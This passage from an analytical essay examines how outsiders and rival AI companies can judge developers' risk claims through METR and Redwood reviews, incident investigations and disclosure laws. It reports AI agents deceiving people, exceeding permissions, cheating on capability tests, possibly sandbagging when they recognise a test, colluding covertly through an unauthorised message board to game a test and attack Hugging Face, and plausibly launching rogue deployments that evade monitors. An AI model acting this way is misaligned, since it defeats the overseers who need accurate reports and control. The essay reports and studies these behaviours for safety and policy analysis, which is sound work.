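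A rival that wants to know how dangerous the technology is should give more weight to the judgment of the people who know the evidence best. If a company's chief executive puts a risk at 1% and the researchers who ran the tests put it at 10%, the researchers' figure should count for more, even though the company will act on the chief executive's. But knowledge of the evidence is often divided, so one team may know what a model can do and another how well the safeguards work. People who choose safety work may also have been more worried than their colleagues to begin with.

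A recorded spread of internal opinion would help with both questions, especially if people gave probabilities instead of yes or no answers. Suppose the three bodies in the first example put these probabilities on the two facts, and each treats the facts as independent:

| Body | Model is dangerous | Safeguards are inadequate | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Safety team | 90% | 90% | 81% |
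| Board | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Average | 63% | 63% | 33% |

The contradiction is gone, since the average probability that both claims are true can be 33% while the average for each is 63%. The votes alone didn't show how much risk the three bodies saw. Two of them voted to release the model, but the average probability across all three that it is dangerous and poorly protected is 33%, and even the leadership's figure is 9%. Depending on what "dangerous" means, either number might be high enough to alarm a rival. The rival would need the last column in full, because multiplying the average answers to the two factual questions would give 40% instead of 33%.

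Such a written record has drawbacks. Sutskever worried that his memo would leak, and it became an exhibit in a competitor's lawsuit. Employees who expect outsiders to read their estimates may adjust them, and company lawyers may prefer that nobody write them down. The record would be more reliable if a third-party assessor asked everyone the same question before the release decision, kept the answers anonymous, and reported the response rate, the original answers, and any later corrections.

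On balance, the spread is the most useful of the three, provided that it separates the decision-makers' estimates from everyone else's. Companies could test this by having an assessor keep sealed estimates from leaders, safety staff and directors for every major release over a year or two, then compare them with what the company did and what went wrong. If the leaders predicted incidents as well as the safety staff did, a rival would lose little by relying on the leaders' estimates alone. If the safety staff foresaw incidents that the leaders missed, the company's official risk judgment would be a poor substitute for what its own people knew.

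## Whether published safety conclusions match the evidence inside

To judge whether the evidence supports a company's official view of a risk, outsiders need to know what the company concludes, what evidence it publishes and what further evidence it holds. A reader who has only a system card can make part of this assessment.

| Step | What the reader can do |
| --- | --- |
| Find the company's conclusion | Usually possible, though the wording may be vague |
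| Examine the published evidence | Possible, but not to confirm that the figures are right |
| Learn what else the company knows | Not possible |
| Judge whether the conclusion follows | Possible only for the published evidence |

A reader who sees only the published results can catch a company claiming more than those results show. But the company may have unpublished results that justify the claim or refute it, and the reader can't tell which.

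### Criticism of evaluation reports in 2025

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their models' dangerous capabilities as of June 2025. His main complaint was that the companies reported that their models did well on tests of these capabilities without explaining how the results showed that the models were safe. For example, OpenAI gave its model o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain why or say what results would have led it to a different conclusion.

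He also thought that companies often failed to bring out what their models could do. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman believed that Meta's model wasn't in fact dangerous, so Meta had reached a true conclusion from a bad test. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. The number of attempts matters a great deal, since a model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. (Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples of poor testing, because too little was public for a systematic comparison.)

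Companies and assessors have since fixed some of this. Anthropic now publishes risk reports and has let METR compare several of them with unpublished evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), its staff helped write two standards, STREAM and AEF-1. STREAM covers what companies should report about their tests for chemical and biological dangers, and AEF-1 covers the independence, access and openness of outside evaluators. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with STREAM and still found areas where companies disclosed little.

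Critics now worry more about tests of whether a model has harmful aims. A 2026 article by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that these tests are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. Models probably recognise many of the tests as tests, and could deliberately do badly on those that measure their ability to act covertly.

### What METR found behind Anthropic's risk reports

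METR reviewed three of Anthropic's safety arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. Two were about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The other was about the danger of AI automating research and development. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low but found weaknesses in the argument.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the earliest of these arguments as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. A small METR team read an uncensored draft, an internal critique and samples of test data for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that training had not taught the model to write misleadingly innocent reasoning.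 That assumption mattered because Anthropic's monitors check the model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

Anthropic initially said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had apparently not been hiding the problem, since it learned of it only by investigating METR's question. An assessor who only read the company's existing files would have missed it.

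METR's other checks were weaker. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That person's account didn't differ substantially from the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power separated one model from the next.

Private evidence sometimes helped Anthropic's case. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR withdrew three objections after receiving answers that were not in Anthropic's report. METR also learned that an Anthropic test of how well the model could carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected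 errors.

A rival can't assume that everything a company leaves out is bad news, as it could in the simplest model of disclosure. Anthropic, for example, omitted some facts that would have strengthened its case. METR also thought it was reasonable for Anthropic to withhold all five passages it redacted from the report, though METR would have published some of the information in one of them.

METR's main objections concerned evidence that Anthropic didn't have. METR argued that if Opus 4.6 could tell when it was being tested, its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and it found little in the report that set an upper limit on what the model could do. It wanted Anthropic to make predictions that tests could disprove, a request similar to one Stein-Perlman had made nine months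 earlier.

The gap between conclusion and evidence was widest in May. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's reliance on its survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer available was a chance of less than 50% that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

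METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast. METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it relied on the original report alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

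That evidence supports the conclusion, but much of it arrived after Anthropic had released the model. Similarly, METR said in March that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company can't use evidence gathered after a release to decide beforehand whether the release is safe. Such evidence would be even less useful for a model whose first serious failure might be a catastrophe.

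| Review | METR's verdict on the risk | Main weakness METR found | Objections after Anthropic's replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Agreed it was low | The model might hide harmful aims without reasoning about them in writing | 12, down from 23 |
| March 2026 | Agreed it was very low but not negligible | Weak tests of the model's aims and abilities | Eight fewer |
| May 2026 | Agreed it was very low | Too much weight on a small staff survey | Two fewer, given expected corrections |

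Anthropic took the criticism seriously enough to send METR a revised Opus 4.6 report six days after receiving the draft review. But a better-written argument doesn't make a model safer, and the review didn't change Anthropic's overall conclusion in any of the three cases.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. It also retroactively worsened its rating for some chemical and biological dangers after discovering that a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. METR had said in May that it had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons,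 so a rival would have been wrong to take METR's agreement as approval of the whole report.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz complained that the August report conceded several of his objections without changing its conclusions. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but hadn't. METR later published reviews of two sections, one in October and one in November.

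### Four companies in one assessment

METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. METR was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission.

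METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make one highly robust. It judged, for example, that they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. METR expected highly robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, though outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

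METR reviewed whole companies instead of single models at their release, so it could cover the internal use that worries Apollo Research. It also had more freedom than in its earlier work. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could publish, but none could veto the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response to their comments.

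Each company could also leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not say that it had left. Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR would mention this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed this way without a note.

METR was unusually frank that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies had influenced the project's design and some of its judgments. It let companies leave silently, challenged relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

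METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for them to take part, but it means they can learn much less about any one rival from the report, which is still good evidence about the industry as a whole. If Google reads that agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, it still doesn't know whether OpenAI is more careful than Meta.

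METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In late October, METR's list of its risk assessments still included only the first Frontier Risk Report.

### One set of tests, three results

Assessors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and one assessor can get very different numbers from it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated, by exploiting faults in the tests or breaking their rules, more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup.

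A made-up case shows why this matters. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the assessor discards the five tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. METR faced the same choice with real data:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
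| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks. Without lying, a company could report the lowest figure to reassure regulators while a competitor reported the highest to alarm them.

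The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the assessor wants to know. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hacking should also look at how the model cheated, since that took skill, but shouldn't conclude that it could do 270 hours of honest work. Choosing the rule before the test, as METR had, stops an assessor from picking the number it prefers, but that number may still be wrong. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model could do.

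METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is reasonable, but a rival that distrusted OpenAI would have to discount part of the evidence for it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's article before publication. METR understood that the company would check only for confidential information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

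The model's bad behaviour can also be interpreted in more than one way. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the misconduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is consistent with its reasoning about Opus 4.6, which had worried it more because the developer's tests had missed some misbehaviour. So a rival needs to know whether the company caught the problem itself, as well as how often the model misbehaved.

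A company that catches obvious misconduct may still miss misconduct by a model that is good at hiding its actions, since that model would leave less evidence. METR said that an ordinary pre-release test could not settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's account of a serious failure with an outside investigation. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

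*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reported on what the agents had been trying to do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, as OpenAI invited them back twice because of limitations in the data they had seen.

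Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) describes about 1,200 agents, supposedly working separately, that communicated through an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on their test within four hours, then spent days working together to get the test to accept it. Such sustained cooperation is more worrying than a single agent's mistake.

OpenAI defined the incident as the week from 7 to 13 July, whereas the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, looked at events from 26 June onwards. The earlier period matters for understanding how the behaviour began and whether the company could have noticed it sooner.

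Where the two accounts agree, they don't independently confirm each other, because the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with data that OpenAI gave them. A gap in OpenAI's records would probably have affected both accounts. The investigators stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That is useful assurance about the material they saw, but it can't cover records they didn't know existed.

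In late July, METR proposed a much longer investigation, which it thought could take weeks or months. Outsiders would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training had caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six days may be enough to learn what a group of agents did, but it takes longer to find out why they did it and whether the company's repairs will work.

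In a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator called the attack "a major warning shot" and wrote that it might be the last one people get. A rival company judging the danger would want to read such opinions alongside the official findings, if the two were clearly distinguished.

An investigation of one incident also gives no assurance about others. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer, the Associated Press reported. To interpret a delay like this, outsiders need to know when the company found out, as well as when the agents acted and when the company told the public. A long wait before the company found out suggests weak monitoring, while a long wait afterward suggests reluctance to share bad news or a lengthy investigation.

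### Which terms a rival could trust

Embedded evaluators could answer questions that a short visit can't. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit them, and the arrangements they made in October and November, described earlier, partly kept those promises. METR has also published the results of some work inside the companies. Early in the year, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new weaknesses. The companies allowed METR to publish this, which is a good sign, though a three-week visit falls short of continuing access.

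How far a rival should trust such findings depends on the terms the assessors worked under. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the assessors' conflicts of interest and how much access they had, so many readers can't find out what the terms were. The table compares terms that assessors have worked under with terms that would convince a competitor more easily.

| Term | What assessors have had | What would be more convincing |
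| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The company decides what to show, and OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo Research speaks to | The assessor chooses files and staff, and lists any refusals |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto METR's reviews, but no company could veto the Frontier Risk Report | No veto, and a visible mark wherever the company removes something |
| Leaving | Companies could leave the Frontier Risk Report silently | The assessor announces who has joined and who has left |
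| Funding | METR takes donations and no payment, but accepts free use of models | The same, with access that a company can't cancel after a bad finding |

A veto may do less damage than a silent exit, even though it sounds like the worst of these problems. Suppose half of all risk reports reach sound conclusions, and an assessor endorses 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. An endorsement then raises the chance that a report is sound from 50% to 75%. If the company blocks every critical review, a published endorsement still raises the chance to 75%. If outsiders know that a review took place but never see it, they should put the chance that the report is sound at about 13%.

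Outsiders can tell that a review is missing only if they know about it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in March and May, but it let METR say publicly that they were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one never appeared. When a company leaves a project silently, nobody outside knows that anything is missing.

Pressure on the assessor's judgment is a more serious problem because it makes endorsements less informative. If an assessor that wants to stay welcome endorses 60% of unsound reports instead of 30%, an endorsement raises the chance that a report is sound from 50% to only 60%. METR's admission that working relationships affected its choices suggests some such pressure, but the pressure seems limited, since METR published the admission and called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

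More money would only partly help. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without free credits from any one company, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period would protect its independence better than another donation. Some laws now require outside audits. Assessors also have to protect what they learn, because companies will open their files more readily to an assessor they think is secure. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believed no sensitive information had leaked.

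Unlike the public, a rival also needs to know whether a particular competitor is more or less dangerous than it claims. A joint finding about four companies isn't enough for this. The assessor would have to publish a separate verdict on each company, using the same questions and the same rules for awkward cases such as cheating.

Assessors could also measure how much outsiders miss. An assessor would record how large it thinks the risk is and whether the published evidence supports the company's conclusion, both before and after seeing the private evidence, and publish both sets of answers. If the answers seldom changed over several releases by each company, rivals could rely on published reports, but if they changed often, rivals would need an assessor with private access before they believed a company's conclusion. METR's reviews suggest that private evidence often changes its view of particular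 claims but has not yet overturned a company's main conclusion. However, all three reviews were about Anthropic, and METR agreed with the company partly because the models were still limited.

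## Laws that make false or missing risk statements costly

In the cheap-talk models, a company faces no penalty for lying about risk. A law can change that by imposing one. A company then does better to tell the truth if it would gain less from lying than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

Penalties differ enormously between the laws that now apply to AI companies. The table assumes a 10% chance of getting caught. It uses Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026 (from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) and the $81 billion investors paid for its shares that November.

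| Law | Highest penalty | Expected cost of a lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| European Union's AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, here about $1 billion | About $105 million |
| US Securities Act | Investors' losses, here up to $81 billion | Up to $8.1 billion |

In an earlier example, a rival's slowdown was worth $2 billion to a company commercially. Only the Securities Act could deter a lie worth that much, and only if the lie misled investors and cost them about a quarter of what they paid.

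### When silence is safer than honesty

A law that penalizes only false statements can lead a company to stay silent about a danger instead of disclosing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has found a serious danger in its model. Compared with saying nothing, calling the model safe would bring in $2 million of extra sales, and an honest warning would lose $3 million. With no law, the company calls the model safe. If false statements carry an expected penalty of $5 million, calling the model safe would lose $3 million overall, the same as an honest warning, so the company does best by saying nothing.

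A penalty for omissions makes silence costly too, but the penalty can be set too high. Suppose a warning costs $3 million and a company that loses a lawsuit over a missing warning pays $100 million in damages. A company that has found a serious danger and stays silent has a 10% chance of losing such a lawsuit, so it expects to lose $10 million. A silent company that has found little danger still has a 1% chance, because accidents happen anyway and juries judge with hindsight, so it expects to lose $1 million. Only the first company warns, and a rival can infer from the warning that it has found a serious danger.

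If damages are $1 billion, the figures rise to $100 million and $10 million, so both companies warn and the rival learns nothing. In this example, warnings are informative only if damages are between $30 million and $300 million. A situation in which every company warns may also persist, because customers stop reacting to the warnings, and then even a small threat of damages is enough to make companies keep giving them.

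### What securities law punishes

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The main part of the statement, the prospectus, includes a section on "risk factors", the things that could make the investment go badly. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares are liable unless they investigated properly, so they too have reason to check the statement.

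The law is more lenient about what a company says once its shares are trading. Investors who sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 must show that the company meant to deceive or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate the rule's ban on misleading statements by staying silent about a subject, though it can by telling a half-truth. Google's parent company and Meta have been public for years, so their investors usually have to rely on this weaker rule.

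Neither law does much to deter companies from exaggerating danger. Investors who bought shares despite a warning have no loss to claim if the danger turns out to be small. Securities law therefore makes a company's reassurances more believable, but not its warnings. Yet a rival deciding whether to slow down mostly needs to know whether the warnings are true.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, or 28%. For SpaceX, the owner of xAI, they filled 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, which is at most 15%.

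The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of how worried the company is. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company that is liable for omissions has good reason to list many risks, even if most are remote.

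The best-known sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing says that people inside the company, along with researchers, regulators and others, have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This careful wording is plainly true as a report of what people have said, but it doesn't tell readers whether Anthropic's leaders share the concern or how likely they think a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays the danger down "quite a lot".

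None of the passages quoted in the press gives a probability. Yet Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. (His 25% may also cover disasters short of extinction.)

Companies have good legal reasons to leave such a number out. SEC rules require them to describe material risks but not to state the odds. The protection US law gives many corporate forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be false if the speaker doesn't sincerely hold it, or misleading if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had written that it believed the risk was 5% while internal messages showed that its leaders thought it was 20%, investors could have sued. Staff also disagree,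 so almost any number would contradict somebody's written estimate.

Securities law punishes a company for misstating its beliefs, as a rival would want, but the company can avoid the penalty by not stating them. The sentence about existential risk leaves out what the company believes.

Rivals can learn more from statements about things that have already happened, because a court can check them. Courts have become stricter about such statements. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue part of a case against Facebook, which had described the misuse of its users' data as something that could happen when it already had. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic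 also says there that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

These admissions are decent evidence that Anthropic knows of serious problems. But a rival that reads Anthropic's system cards would already know much of this, and the admissions don't show how Anthropic weighs the problems against its safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and its prospectus says it can't guarantee that those calls will be right.

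The prospectus may be more useful as evidence of Anthropic's incentives. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. Investors could sue if the company misled them about its plans, so a competitor hoping that Anthropic alone will hold back has reason to take this seriously.

Securities law also deals only with what investors might lose. Even in a catastrophe that killed millions of people, a shareholder could lose no more than the price of the shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

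The law can also discourage companies from speaking. When a columnist asked Anthropic about its prospectus, the company declined to comment, citing the "quiet period" rules that limit what a company may say during an offering, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

### OpenAI's unpublished filing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed its own registration statement confidentially. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* explains that this lets regulators review a filing before the public can read it. A company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so for now its rivals can't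 see how it describes catastrophic risk to investors.

Anthropic's filing was confidential for 147 days, from 1 June to 26 October. Rivals learned nothing from it in that time, but they could reasonably assume that Anthropic's lawyers were already checking its public statements against the draft.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

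Unlike securities law, the ban could apply to exaggeration, because overstating a catastrophic risk is also making a false statement about it. California's attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law, would have to prove that the company was less worried than it claimed. Without the good-faith exception, a company that honestly called a risk small and turned out to be wrong might face a fine.

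The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to give a probability, or require executives to discuss the risks in interviews or blog posts, where the ban on false statements gives them a reason to say less. Amodei still gave his warning about botnets more than eight months after the law took effect, while Anthropic's share sale was pending.

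SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. These employees are among the most likely to recognise a lie. But even if their reports raised a developer's chance of getting caught from 10% to 50%, the expected cost of a lie would be only $500,000, because the fine is so small.

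As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 prohibited knowing omissions as well as false statements in the documents it required.

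Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Unlike a rival, an auditor can compare a company's claims with its internal records, but rivals learn only what the auditor or the company publishes.

Two California bills concern the people who check AI systems. An early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Rivals would have learned mainly that a model had passed. Because the certificate would also have weakened the threat of liability, its value would have depended on how strict the certifiers were. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Rivals would have learned something about the auditors, but nothing directly about what an AI company believes.

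### Europe's private risk reports

The EU's AI Act asks for information much closer to what a rival wants. It requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and help with making weapons. Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. (Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the Act.)

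Signatories to the safety chapter agree to estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, though they may use words instead of numbers. Before releasing a model, they must send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The report contains the company's official risk judgment and the reasons for it. But rivals don't get to read the full report, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risks.

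Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers when it demands documents or information. A company therefore can't protect itself by leaving out the awkward part of an answer. It also gains little by warning of everything, since the AI Office can ask follow-up questions and test the model itself.

| Law | What rivals can read | What only officials or auditors see |
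| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities Act | The final prospectus | Confidential drafts |
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Incident reports |
| SB 315 | Any audit findings that become public | The records behind them |
| EU AI Act and Code | Some summaries | Full risk reports and answers to the Commission |

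Rivals often can't see the most relevant information. Under SB 53, for instance, a large developer regularly sends California's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which may be more capable than any it sells. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. A competitor can be fairly confident that the summary exists and that lying in it is illegal, but doesn't know whether its contents are alarming.

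### Enforcement so far

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework. The best-known allegation under the law came in February 2026, within weeks of it taking effect. *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with "High" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The company said it was confident it had complied.

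The dispute shows a weakness in punishing companies for breaking their own rules. A company with a precise framework is easier to catch breaking it, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, from which rivals learn less. Regulators could limit this by requiring a minimum level of detail in frameworks.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency had also opened an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerns AI safety and began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It could therefore challenge a false claim that a product is safe, but it would have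 little reason to pursue a company that frightened its customers unnecessarily. Companies' answers to the FTC are usually confidential, so rivals would learn most if it brought a case and published evidence.

The White House accord, signed the day before that confirmation, has no legal force, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding". In it, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment, which is a weak penalty if its rivals are breaking it too. However, a company that falsely told investors it was keeping the accord could be liable under securities law, and one that misled consumers about it could face FTC action. Rivals should therefore trust a promise more once a company has repeated it in a prospectus.

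### A law that would reveal more

A law would help rivals only if it made companies state what they believe and protected them when an honest belief turned out to be wrong. It could require each large developer to publish its leaders' estimates of the chance of a defined catastrophe over a fixed period, one for if the industry races and one for if it slows down. A company would be liable only if its records showed that the leaders believed something else. Leaders might then avoid writing down their real estimates, so outside auditors would need to question them separately.

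The penalty would also have to be much larger than SB 53's. To deter a lie worth $2 billion to a company, it would have to exceed $20 billion if the chance of getting caught were 10%, or $4 billion if auditors and whistleblowers raised that chance to 50%.

Researchers can already test whether the existing laws discourage honesty by comparing what executives said about catastrophic risk in interviews in the year before SB 53 took effect and the year after. If executives became vaguer while the reports the law requires became more detailed, the law would have moved information into the reports but reduced candour elsewhere. If the risk factors in OpenAI's forthcoming prospectus repeat Anthropic's sentences about humanity almost word for word, rivals should treat those sentences as lawyers' boilerplate and look for the facts that only one of the two companies had to admit.

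## Whether companies can share risk judgments in confidence

A company that won't publish its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, for fear that investors will sue, might still share it with rivals in private. Confidentiality would protect the company from customers and investors who react badly to alarm. But as described earlier, those audiences can also discourage it from exaggerating, so confidentiality could remove a check on exaggeration.

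### Why companies keep their estimates to themselves

A risk estimate can reveal a trade secret. If a company's estimate of the danger from AI-run research rose from 2% to 10% in a month, rivals would guess that its models had just become much better at research. Anthropic had a similar worry when it redacted METR's study of its acceleration.

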